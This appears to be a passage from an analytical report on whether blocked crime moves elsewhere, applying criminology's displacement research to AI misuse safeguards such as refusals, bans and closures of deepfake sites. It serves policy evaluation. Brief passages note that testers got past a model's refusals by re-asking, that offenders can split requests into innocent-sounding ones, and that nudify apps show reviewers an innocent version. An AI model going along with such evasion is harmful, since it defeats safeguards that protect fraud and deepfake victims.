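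Anderljung and colleagues use the term Misuse Chain for the steps that a misuse must go through before it causes harm. The idea is close to a crime script. A provider can act only on the steps that involve its model. They argue that society will also need to place new restrictions on other things offenders need, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. This screening applies whether the customer got the sequence from a leading chatbot, an uncensored model or a textbook. It also affects far fewer people than a filter on every biology question would, because most people who ask about viruses never order DNA.

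Payment checks have the same advantage against fraud. A bank can delay a large transfer to a new recipient or ask the customer what it is for, however convincing the scammer's messages were. The bank that declined a transfer by one of Heiding and Lermen's volunteers did not need to know whether a person or an AI had written the scam. Banks can also close the accounts that receive the money, and the supply of these accounts may be what limits how much a gang can steal.

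An offender can try to avoid DNA screening by looking for a supplier that doesn't do it, just as a thief in Britain could look for a car without a steering lock. Attacks with engineered viruses are also too rare for anyone to measure screening's effect by counting them. Payment checks are easier to evaluate because a bank can compare its losses before and after changing them. However, they annoy customers and put much of the cost of AI-assisted fraud on banks.

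Restrictions on the model or the platform matter most for crimes that offer no later chance to intervene effectively. A sexualised image, for example, harms its subject once other people see it, and taking it down afterwards is slow and often incomplete. In investment fraud, the money still has to pass through a bank, so a payment check may prevent more harm than another filter on text.

Using both kinds of defence helps most if they stop different offenders. Suppose a filter and a payment check each stop half of all attempted frauds. If they work independently, a quarter of the attempts succeed. If both stop the same attempts by careless offenders, half still succeed even with the second defence.

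## How often blocked crime moves elsewhere

Stopping an attempted crime protects people only if the offender doesn't then succeed another way. Criminologists call this shift displacement, and it has long been critics' main objection to situational prevention. Researchers have looked for displacement in more than a hundred evaluations and usually found that less crime moved than the measure prevented. But they mostly looked in neighbouring streets, and in some of the clearest cases of displacement, offenders switched to a different method or type of crime.

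### Forms of displacement

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, distinguishes five forms.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | Drug dealers leave a patrolled park for another one several blocks away |
| Time | Thieves wait until the patrol has gone home |
| Target | Burglars turn from houses to businesses |
| Method | Burglars who can't get through a gated alley break in at the front |
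| Crime type | A burglar takes up street robbery |

Some lists add a sixth form, in which new offenders take over the opportunity. If police arrest a drug dealer but customers keep coming to the same corner, someone else may start selling there. Guerette calls this replacement, because the original offender hasn't moved. CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, a summary by a British security research centre, gives an example from the port of Rotterdam. After the port tightened security, employees began supplying cocaine traffickers with access cards or helping them bypass checks.

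Displacement is benign if the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, as when a robber turns to petty theft or when crimes that fell on a few repeat victims are spread over many people. It is malign if the new crimes do more harm, as when immobilisers led some car thieves to rob drivers for their keys.

Prevention can also reduce crime beyond the places or targets it covers, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know where extra patrols end and so avoid the surrounding streets too, or they may decide that the whole area is no longer worth the effort. In one burglary prevention scheme in Liverpool, nearby houses without extra security also became safer. Diffusion and displacement can happen together. For example, burglars might avoid all the houses in a district but start stealing from the cars parked there.

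### Why some offenders give up

Criminologists also use the term "hydraulic view" for the idea that opportunity affects where and how crimes happen but not how many, because it treats blocked crime like water under pressure. If this view were right, the displacement share (the fraction of blocked offences that offenders attempt by another route) would be close to 100%.

One reason to expect less displacement is that finding another target takes effort. When the criminologists Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another target after being prevented from committing an offence. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Interviews can't show what burglars do in practice, but these burglars had little obvious reason to exaggerate how easily they were discouraged.

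Offenders also know the streets around their homes, workplaces and friends, including the ways out, but can't judge the risks of an unfamiliar area. Displacement should therefore become less likely with distance. This reasoning applies poorly to online crime, where an offender has no distance to travel and can switch from one AI model to another in minutes.

Criminal opportunities are also not interchangeable. A commuter who can no longer speed on the way to work is unlikely to take a slower route just to speed on it. In interviews about a police crackdown on street drug markets and prostitution, some offenders said they would not move because other offenders controlled the alternative areas. After street closures and intensive policing in a London prostitution area, researchers found little sign that the women working there had moved elsewhere. Many had not been committed to the trade and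 gave it up, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

Tilley uses a thought experiment to argue against the hydraulic view, which holds that the amount of crime is fixed. If everyone removed all their security, almost anyone would expect crime to rise, so existing security must be preventing some crime. This is a good argument against the hydraulic view, but it can't show whether a lock added to one more house prevents a burglary or sends the burglar next door.

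The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects more displacement when offenders are strongly motivated, know other ways to offend and have suitable targets nearby. It expects career criminals and people paying for an addiction to be more likely to switch targets or methods than people who took an easy opportunity. These predictions are plausible, but they come mostly from theory and from patterns in completed projects, and researchers have rarely tested them directly.

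### What the reviews found

The most widely cited figures come from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009). Guerette and Bowers reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational measures and found 102 that had examined displacement or diffusion of benefits, or contained enough data to do so. Many of the 102 covered more than one place or type of crime, which gave 574 observations (the published breakdown by form adds up to 572). Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

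| Form | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Crime type | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Displacement was more common than diffusion for every form except spatial, where diffusion was more common. Their similar overall rates therefore depend on how often researchers checked neighbouring areas, and may not hold for offenders who can easily change their target or method.

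The 26% is how often researchers found displacement, though it is often misread as the share of crime that moved. Suppose four projects each block 100 burglaries, and burglaries move elsewhere in only one of them. Researchers will find displacement in 25% of the projects whether ten burglaries move or all 100 do, but the share of blocked burglaries that moved will be 2.5% in the first case and 25% in the second.

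The figure also gives little indication of how certain each finding was. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently looked for evidence "consistent with" displacement, but many of the evaluations were too weakly designed for a confident answer. A rise in crime nearby could count as displacement even if it had another cause, and displaced crime could go unnoticed. Only 13 of the studies had suitable data to compare how much crime moved with how much was prevented. In those 13, when crime moved, the increase nearby was on average smaller than the reduction in the treated area.

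Earlier, less systematic reviews had reached broadly similar conclusions. In 1993, John Eck found substantial displacement in only 3 of 33 studies. A year later, René Hesseling found no displacement in 40% of 55 studies and at least some in the rest.

#### Later reviews

Kate Bowers, Shane Johnson, Cody Telep and other criminologists later measured the size of the effects instead of only counting studies. One review covered 44 studies of policing focused on particular places and combined the 16 that had enough data. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, any increases nearby were not significant, and diffusion was more likely than displacement. An updated review of situational measures found similar results. A combined analysis of 20 studies of measures covering larger areas found no significant displacement or diffusion.

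*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing at "hot spots", the small places where crime is concentrated. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of 78 tests. The average reduction was small, and even smaller in randomised trials. Benefits were more likely than crime to spread into the surrounding streets. These reviews share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

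A newer synthesis seems to conflict with the 26%. CREST looked for studies published up to March 2021 and found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 that had tried to measure it, or 55%. Most of the difference could come from counting studies rather than observations. If a study checks five neighbouring areas and finds displacement in one, that is one positive result out of five observations, but one out of one study. CREST also included police patrols, which Guerette and Bowers had mostly left out.

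CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement because 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion found it. But researchers may be more likely to measure diffusion after noticing that crime nearby is falling. If all 33 studies were among the 69, and the other 36 had looked for diffusion and found none, the rate would be 43% instead of 91%. It seems safer to conclude that both are common but not inevitable.

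### Measuring how much crime moved

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a way to estimate the amount that moved, called the weighted displacement quotient. It compares the change in a nearby area with the change in the treated area, and uses a control area to allow for wider trends:

quotient = (Da ÷ Ca − Db ÷ Cb) ÷ (Ra ÷ Ca − Rb ÷ Cb)

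Here R is the number of crimes in the treated area, D the number in the nearby area where displaced crime might go, and C the number in the control area. The letters b and a mean before and after the measure. Take a project with these invented figures:

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 | 140 |
| Nearby | 100 | 110 |
| Control | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The quotient is (0.11 − 0.10) ÷ (0.14 − 0.20), or about −0.17. The treated area had 60 fewer crimes and the nearby area had 10 more, so about a sixth of the gain moved and the net reduction was 50. A quotient between 0 and −1 indicates partial displacement, and one below −1 means the nearby increase exceeded the gain. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. The quotient is meaningful only if crime fell in the treated area relative to the control area, because otherwise there is no gain to move.

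The result depends heavily on the control area. If crime there had risen from 1,000 to 1,100, the nearby area's 10% increase would only have matched the general trend, and the quotient would be zero. The increase could also be due to chance. If crimes occur independently of one another, random variation alone could easily add 10 crimes to an area that usually has 100. A 95% range for the change would run from about 18 fewer crimes to 38 more, so the true displacement share could be zero or more than half.

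Analysts can also overestimate a project's effect by using the neighbouring area as the control, because any crime displaced there raises the baseline. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48*, crime falls from 100 to 75 in the treated area and rises from 100 to 110 next door. An analyst who assumes that crime in the treated area would also have risen to 110 would conclude that the project prevented 35 crimes. If the 10 extra crimes next door had moved from the treated area, the project would have prevented only 15.

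The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix D* applies the quotient to a project in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 nearby, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The appendix reports a quotient of 0.411, but these counts give about 0.26. Both figures indicate diffusion, and the appendix's estimate of 131 crimes prevented in total matches the counts. The project combined better lighting and fencing with enforcement and youth work, so the results don't show which part reduced crime nearby.

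Even a well-measured quotient covers only part of the displacement share. It counts recorded crimes in one nearby area, whereas the displacement share also includes failed attempts, moves to more distant places, and changes in method or type of crime, such as a burglar taking up online fraud.

### What the reviews could have missed

Nearly half of the observations in Guerette and Bowers' review concerned moves to another place, and most research on such moves has covered only the area immediately around the project. This makes sense for burglars who prefer familiar streets, but it would usually miss an offender who returned to a neighbourhood where he used to live or moved to a similar market across town. Covering a wider area doesn't fully solve the problem, because a few dozen displaced crimes are hard to detect among thousands of others.

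Most evaluations also follow crime for less than two years, according to Guerette, and offenders may need time to learn a new method. After one British project gated the alleys behind houses, burglars gradually entered more often from the front, though burglary still fell substantially overall. A short study could have found the drop in burglary but missed the change in method. Early displacement might also fade as offenders tire of the extra effort.

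Changes of method and crime type are the hardest to test. Police records may not describe the method in enough detail, and researchers have to guess which other crimes an offender might choose. Most of the 49 checks for changes of method were too poorly designed to be reliable. Offenders can also move to crimes that victims rarely report or notice, such as internet fraud. The reviews are therefore good evidence that street crime doesn't simply move to nearby areas, but much weaker evidence about offenders who can change their tools.

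### Cases in which much of the gain may have moved

#### Extra policing in Bogotá

In 2016, researchers working with the city of Bogotá, Colombia, randomly assigned 1,919 streets with security problems to eight months of more police time, services such as street-light repairs and rubbish collection, both, or neither. Police time rose from 92 minutes a day to 169 on the 756 streets chosen for patrols. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, also tracked crime on nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 metres.

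Blattman and colleagues estimated that the measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but total crime in the city rose by about 800, or 2%. Reported property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the difference between the changes in property and violent crime was. In the version published in 2021, they say they can rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2%.

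The central estimates are too large to be displacement alone. They imply about 900 extra crimes nearby for 100 prevented, and offenders who move to another street are unlikely to commit nine crimes for each one they gave up. Some of the increase is probably random variation, since small errors on each of tens of thousands of streets could easily add up. The trial is better evidence that the policy did not greatly reduce crime than that the policy increased it.

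Blattman and colleagues argue that hot-spot studies could have missed substantial displacement, because the typical one had fewer than 30 places in each group and some looked only one or two blocks away. This is a fair criticism, but Braga and colleagues included an earlier version of the Bogotá results in their review and still found diffusion on average. The split between types of crime may explain the difference. Someone who wants money still wants it after a patrol passes, but someone who was about to start a fight may have calmed down.

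Combining patrols with services may have worked better. Reported crime fell by 46% on the 75 streets that received both, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an American policing research centre's summary of the published trial. But the group was small and its streets happened to start with more crime, so the result needs repeating.

#### Airport screening

American airports introduced metal detectors and passenger screening in the early 1970s after a wave of hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the result as one-for-one substitution, with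 no change in the total number of incidents.

A later review of five studies came to a similar conclusion. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, reports that screening was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period studied. The combined effect was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that the two effects cancelled exactly. The studies were also not independent tests, because four of the five used data from the same two decades.

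Even if another attack replaced every blocked hijacking, the total harm could change. A hijacking endangers everyone on the aircraft, whereas a kidnapping may involve one victim, but an assassination is more likely to end in a death. Judging whether screening was worthwhile would therefore require comparing deaths and injuries as well as incidents. The studies also predate the security measures that airports adopted after 2001, when hijackers used aircraft as weapons and caused far more harm per hijacking than before.

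#### Chip cards

British banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s, which made it much harder to use a stolen or copied card in a shop. Criminals could still buy things by phone or online with only the card's details. According to the banking industry's figures, losses from these remote purchases rose from about £150 million in 2004 to about £330 million in 2008. Total card fraud losses rose from about £505 million to £610 million over the same period, so losses from other card fraud fell by about £75 million.

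Remote fraud grew by more than twice as much as other fraud fell, but some of that growth would have happened without the new cards, because online shopping was expanding quickly and remote fraud was already rising before they arrived. Criminals also copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries whose shops did not yet require a chip. A researcher who checked only British shops would have seen a clear success and missed any fraud that moved online or abroad.

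Remote losses fell to about £220 million in 2011 as banks and retailers improved their checks on online purchases, then rose again. The fall suggests that the new cards had left the next-easiest route open, and that fraudsters were neither determined nor able to steal a fixed amount by whatever means. Protecting that route appears to have reduced fraud for a time, even though the fraudsters' motive had not changed.

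#### Reformulated OxyContin

In August 2010, the American company Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush and dissolve. People who misused the old pills had often crushed them to snort or inject the drug. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but the economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths began to climb the following month. They estimated that one heroin death replaced each opioid death the change prevented.

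Another group of economists, Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula, compared states with different levels of OxyContin misuse before the change. Heroin deaths rose more in the states where misuse had been more common, so a purely national cause, such as a general increase in the heroin supply, is less convincing as the whole explanation. The comparison can't rule out that heroin dealers were already expanding fastest in those states, or that those states were also closing clinics that prescribed opioids too freely.

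Heroin deaths can replace pill deaths one for one even if only some users switch. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people stop misusing a pill that kills 0.5% of its users each year, which prevents five deaths a year. If 250 of them switch to heroin, and it kills 2% of them each year, five people die from heroin instead. The displacement share is only 25%, but heroin is four times as deadly as the pill, so the entire benefit is lost.

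The case also shows that displacement depends on motive. Many suicidal crises pass, which may be why suicides in England and Wales fell after domestic gas became safer. But someone dependent on opioids will need another dose within hours, and in much of the United States a dealer could supply it.

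## Where blocked AI misuse goes

People who could no longer crush OxyContin turned to heroin partly because dealers were already selling it. An AI user whose provider refuses a request or closes an account may also have a substitute available. How much crime these safeguards prevent depends on how good the substitute is and how badly the user wants the result.

### The routes open to a blocked user

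| Route | Cost and trouble | Quality | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or stolen account | Minutes if an email address is enough, more if the provider checks identity | Same as before | Depends on the provider's checks |
| Another provider | Minutes, at similar prices | Similar, but it may refuse too | Wide |
| Open-weight model | Free to download, but takes computing power and some skill | Months behind the best | Wide and permanent |
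| Paid criminal service | A fee, and the risk of being cheated | Often a weak model under a new name | Easy to find for sexual images |
| Older method without AI | Time or wages | As good as it was before AI | Wide |
| Different crime | New skills and contacts | Varies | Depends on the offender |
| Giving up | The lost reward | None | Always |

Blocked users can get access from other users. Sandle (2026), in *AI-as-a-service*, reports that the criminal AI economy is shifting from building models to sharing tools, prompts and access. One person who gets past a check could supply many who can't.

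The criminal services that are easiest to find are "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation, found that a single Google search brought up websites that review and promote these tools. The typical tool gives away a few images before it charges, so a curious person can try this substitute without paying. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the business was worth up to $36 million a year. By contrast, buyers of criminal chatbots for hacking often found them useless.

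An offender who goes back to an older method loses only the uplift from AI. Suppose a gang defrauds 120 people with a chatbot and 100 without it. If a safeguard blocks the chatbot completely, the gang will carry on by hand, so the displacement share will be 100% even though the safeguard prevents 20 frauds.

### Is moving online almost free?

A chatbot user can switch to another website in seconds, and price doesn't stop them either. In the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight models cost much less than the closed ones they matched. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but the testers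 got past this by asking again a few times.

Hughes and colleagues found that members of cybercrime forums had mostly adopted mainstream AI products, even though cheaper models that rarely refuse are available. Mainstream providers can ban these users or report them to the police, so those who stay presumably think the alternatives work less well or don't believe the provider is watching.

The alternatives do involve effort and risk that their prices don't reflect. The offender has to know which model to choose and how to set it up. The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, and a company that rents out computing power will want payment and may notice what the customer is doing. A criminal seller may take the money and deliver nothing. Even a good model needs other software to run a scam or an attack.

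Most of these obstacles only have to be overcome once, and they shrink as other people release ready-made tools. According to Epoch AI's summary of its research, *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. Lack of hardware is therefore a temporary obstacle for any given level of ability.

Switching between two mainstream chatbots probably is almost free. Leaving them altogether isn't, at least for a beginner acting alone.

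### Which misuses move easily

*Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) offers a way to predict when one crime will replace another. A crime's "choice-structuring properties" are the features that matter to the person choosing it, such as the payoff, the skill and equipment it takes, the risk, and whether it means facing the victim. Displacement is likely only if the substitute shares the properties that the offender cares about. Picking pockets and robbing a bank both yield cash, but they differ in nearly everything else, so few pickpockets would see bank robbery as a substitute.

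Applied to AI, the idea gives the following predictions. They are inferences from the theory, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Misuse | What the offender wants | Nearest substitute | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing scam messages | Money, from fluent text in bulk | Almost any model, or a hired writer | Moves easily |
| Undressing a classmate's photograph on a whim | A quick, free result and an audience | A nudify site that soon charges | Many give up |
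| Collecting fake nudes of celebrities | The images, and other collectors' company | Another forum | Moves easily |
| Finding unknown software flaws | The most capable model | An open-weight model some months behind | Moves slowly |
| Planning a biological attack | Expert guidance, in secret | Scientific papers or a weaker model | Persists with less help |

The second and third rows involve much the same image, so a provider can't tell from the request alone whether a refused user will go elsewhere. The Grok case fits the second row because the chatbot showed the result to an audience for free.

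With this approach, an analyst can usually find some property to explain any result afterwards. If many users had moved to nudify sites after Grok refused them, the analyst could have pointed out that Grok and the sites both offered nude images. The predictions are useful only if researchers write them down before the safeguard changes.

### How far open-weight models trail

For crimes that need a capable model, the best open-weight model limits what a provider's safeguards can prevent. Researchers usually measure how far it lags behind closed models by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the open-weight model's current score.

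*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag of the leading open-weight model will grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. A lag measured on launch day therefore understates the typical lag.

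Open-weight models seem to lag further in hacking ability. The AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looked at how long a task models can handle.

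| Measured by | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute | Separate hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4–5 months |
| AI Security Institute | Long simulated attacks, mid-2026 | Nearly 7 months for the best open model |
| Mozilla | Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
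| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

These figures may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and an offender's task is more like a secret test.

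The lag hardly matters for a simple crime. A scam message has to be good enough to get a reply, and models have long been able to write one. Once an open-weight model is good enough, a better closed model adds little, so safeguards on the closed model prevent little. Open-weight models may already be good enough for some harder tasks too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

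The lag matters more when offenders compete with defenders. If a software company can search its own code with the best model for six months before criminals have anything comparable, it can fix many of the flaws they would have found. The AI Security Institute calls this period "preparation time". The fixes protect only those who install them, and the extra time doesn't help victims of scams.

### What happened after closures

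The best-studied closure is that of MrDeepFakes, a website for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The site was itself a product of displacement. According to NYU Tandon's *Studying the online deepfake community*, it appeared in February 2018, just over a week after Reddit removed its deepfake forum. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reports that by November 2023 it held 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views. It closed on 5 May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act.

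*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* followed three other sites through September 2025. For each deepfake section, the researchers built a comparison from the site's other pornographic sections, weighted so that their combination tracked the deepfake section before the House vote. They measured how far the deepfake section departed from this comparison over the next 23 weeks.

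On Website A, the deepfake section gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week. On Website B, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts and 11 contributors a week, while the sections for "fakes" and celebrities showed no significant change. The increase in requests on 4chan was larger but less certain. None of the sites showed a sustained fall.

The researchers interpret this mainly as displacement, but the increase is too large for displacement alone to explain. MrDeepFakes had 1,880 contributors over the years with data and averaged fewer than 200 posts a week. Website A gained about 2,600 newly active contributors in 23 weeks. Some people may be counted twice, since "newly active" means only that someone hadn't posted for two months. Some former MrDeepFakes viewers may also have started to post. Even so, much of the growth must have come from sources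 other than displacement.

Timing is another difficulty. Website A began to pull ahead of its comparison in mid-March, weeks before the vote and the closure. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to a British online safety deadline that month. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which disrupted its trend just before the vote. Image generators were also improving throughout 2025, which would raise the number of deepfakes without affecting other pornography.

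So there is no sign that posting fell, and it probably rose. The study counted only posts, so it cannot show whether the audience for MrDeepFakes' videos found the same material elsewhere. It also tested a law that the authorities had barely begun to use. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) describes two arrests under the act in May 2026, months after the study's data end.

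#### Action against nudify services

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, and the number of tools involved had reached 22 by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Even so, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months before. One well-known site had more than doubled its usual traffic, to 1.98 million visits. If it was among the ten, the other nine together lost about 7% of their visits, which would be consistent with users moving between sites.

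*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the British think tank ISD, later found 181 such websites with over 40 million unique visitors a month. Use may not have quadrupled, because ISD counted many more sites and may have counted a person who visited three of them three times. About 52% of the traffic to the ten largest sites came from people who went straight to the address. Removing a site from search results or advertising would do little to stop these people, though it could keep newcomers away.

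In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 celebrity deepfake sites, the largest known action of its kind. Bradbury (2026) reports in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* that the sites held videos of about 1,200 people. Judging the effect of the seizure will require traffic counts from the surviving sites, because traffic to the seized sites falls to zero whether viewers move to other sites or stop watching.

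### Moving out of sight

Displacement can be malign even if the offender commits the same crime against the same victim. If he switches from a provider's model to one he runs on his own computer, no provider can spot, ban or report him.

Suppose 1,000 offenders use a monitored chatbot, and the provider catches 300 of them before they do harm. The other 700 succeed. The provider then introduces a strict filter that blocks all 1,000. If 500 of them move to an unmonitored model and succeed there, the filter has reduced harm, but if 800 do, it has increased harm. The filter helps only if fewer than 700 move and succeed, and this threshold would be lower if the monitoring had caught more offenders.

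The argument is weak where monitoring catches few offenders. If the provider catches 2%, the filter does good unless more than 98% move and succeed. The argument also doesn't imply that a provider should help criminals in order to monitor them. A provider can refuse a harmful request and leave the account open for a while, although the offender may then get the same help through a series of innocent-sounding requests. For a crime that could kill many people, it seems wiser to refuse at once and report the user if the evidence is good enough.

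Operators can avoid detection without moving elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises an investigation by WIRED magazine into more than 400 connected apps and domains, many of which posed as everyday tools such as language lessons. Once installed, an app contacted a server that determined whether the user saw the innocent version or a sexual deepfake generator. One apparent trigger for the explicit version was arriving through a Facebook or Instagram advertisement, so a reviewer who downloaded an app directly might have seen only a pet portrait tool. Apple removed 19 of the apps, and Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025.

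A provider that looks only at its own records will count each of these moves as a success, because harmful requests and bans both fall whether users stop or move somewhere harder to monitor.

### When one provider's action discourages use elsewhere

Diffusion of benefits could work for AI as it does for burglary. If one company closes someone's account, that person may suspect that other companies share information and stop asking them too. A teenager who learns from one website's warning that fake nudes are illegal will know this when using other websites. Providers also influence one another. According to the deepfake study, Civitai, long associated with making such images, changed its policies in anticipation of the Take It Down Act.

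No study has yet shown that a safeguard at one AI provider reduced misuse at another. The closest evidence comes from attack-for-hire services, where attacks fell overall for 13 weeks after one forum's market closed. That market was a shared supplier, which a single chatbot rarely is. This kind of spillover, called diffusion of benefits, also depends on offenders being unsure who is watching, and forum members who tell each other which services refuse will quickly lose that uncertainty. Diffusion is more plausible among people acting alone, who have nobody to ask.

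### Measuring displacement across providers

A provider that wants to estimate the displacement share knows roughly how many attempts it blocked. The extra attempts by other routes are harder to count, because someone first has to decide where to look. Burglary researchers look in the next street. Ife and colleagues propose defining a "cyberplace" by its location, state and function. For AI misuse, function is probably the best guide to where to look. If an image generator blocks an attempt, the equivalent of the next street is another service that edits photographs.

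#### Shared ban data

Providers could compare scrambled versions of banned users' phone numbers or payment details. Suppose one company bans 1,000 people, and 150 of them open accounts at other participating companies within a month. If 50 would have done so anyway, judging by similar users who kept their accounts, the bans led about 100 people to move, or 10% of those banned. This is a minimum, because it misses people who changed their details or turned to an open-weight model. It also counts people rather than attempts, and one person who moves may make more attempts than all the others combined. Companies would need rules to protect users banned by mistake.

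#### Prices of illicit services

If a new safeguard sends people to criminal services, the extra demand should raise prices there, whereas prices should stay the same if the blocked users give up. But sellers of software can serve more customers at almost no cost, so their prices may not change even when sales double. Researchers would need to track sales or visits as well as prices. They would also need to separate the safeguard's effect from that of a better open-weight model, which could lower prices in the same month.

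#### Staggered introduction

A provider could introduce a filter in ten of twenty countries, chosen at random, and in the other ten two months later. If the filter blocks 10,000 attempts a week in the first ten countries, and attempts on other services there rise by 2,500 a week relative to the other ten, the measured displacement share is 25%. Randomising by country is better here than randomising by user, because data on visits to other websites often include the visitor's country but not their identity.

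This would also be stronger evidence than a single closure. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten countries from twenty, so chance is much easier to rule out than with the ten forums in the 4chan analysis. Some users would avoid the filter by disguising their location. Website B's administrators already encourage British users to do this to get round age checks. A provider shouldn't delay a safeguard against a severe harm for an experiment, but many safeguards reach users in stages anyway.

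None of these methods can detect a model running on a private computer. Researchers could ask convicted offenders what they used, or check whether victims' reports fell by as much as the provider's count.

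## Building an estimate of misuse risk

Besides the displacement share, an estimate of misuse risk needs to include how many people would consider the crime, how many of them try it, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. Combining these numbers takes only multiplication and subtraction, but finding believable values is much harder. AI developers' capability tests help estimate only the success rate.

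### The harm equation

For one group of offenders and one type of crime, the expected harm in a year is:

harm = people interested × share who attempt × success rate × harm per success

The people interested are those who might try the crime if it looked easy and safe enough. The success rate is the share of attempts that harm a victim. This version assumes that each person makes one attempt a year. For a crime such as phishing, where one person may make thousands of attempts a year, the analyst adds the number of attempts per person as a fifth factor.

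The analyst adds up the harm from every group, then does the same calculation for a world in which the AI model isn't available:

risk from the model = total harm with it − total harm without it

A world without the model still has search engines, accomplices and all the other models that offenders could use.

### An example with novices and experts

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 novices and 200 experts are interested in a type of online fraud.

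| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People interested | 10,000 | 200 |
| Share who attempt | 5% | 80% |
| Attempts | 500 | 160 |
| Success rate | 2% | 25% |
| Successes | 10 | 40 |
| Harm per success | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| Harm in a year | £50,000 | £800,000 |

The experts are 2% of the people and do 94% of the harm. Suppose a new AI model raises the novices' success rate from 2% to 6% and the experts' from 25% to 30%. The novices succeed 30 times instead of 10, which adds £100,000 of harm. The experts succeed 48 times instead of 40, which adds £160,000. An uplift trial would find a ratio of 3 for novices and 1.2 for experts, even though the experts account for more of the extra harm.

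That calculation leaves out people who attempt the fraud only because of the model. If the share of novices who attempt it also doubles, to 10%, novices succeed 60 times and do £300,000 of harm. That is an increase of £250,000, which is larger than the increase from experts. Doubling the attempts alone would have added £50,000, and tripling the success rate alone would have added £100,000. Together the changes add more than the sum of their separate effects because the additional novices also succeed at the higher rate.

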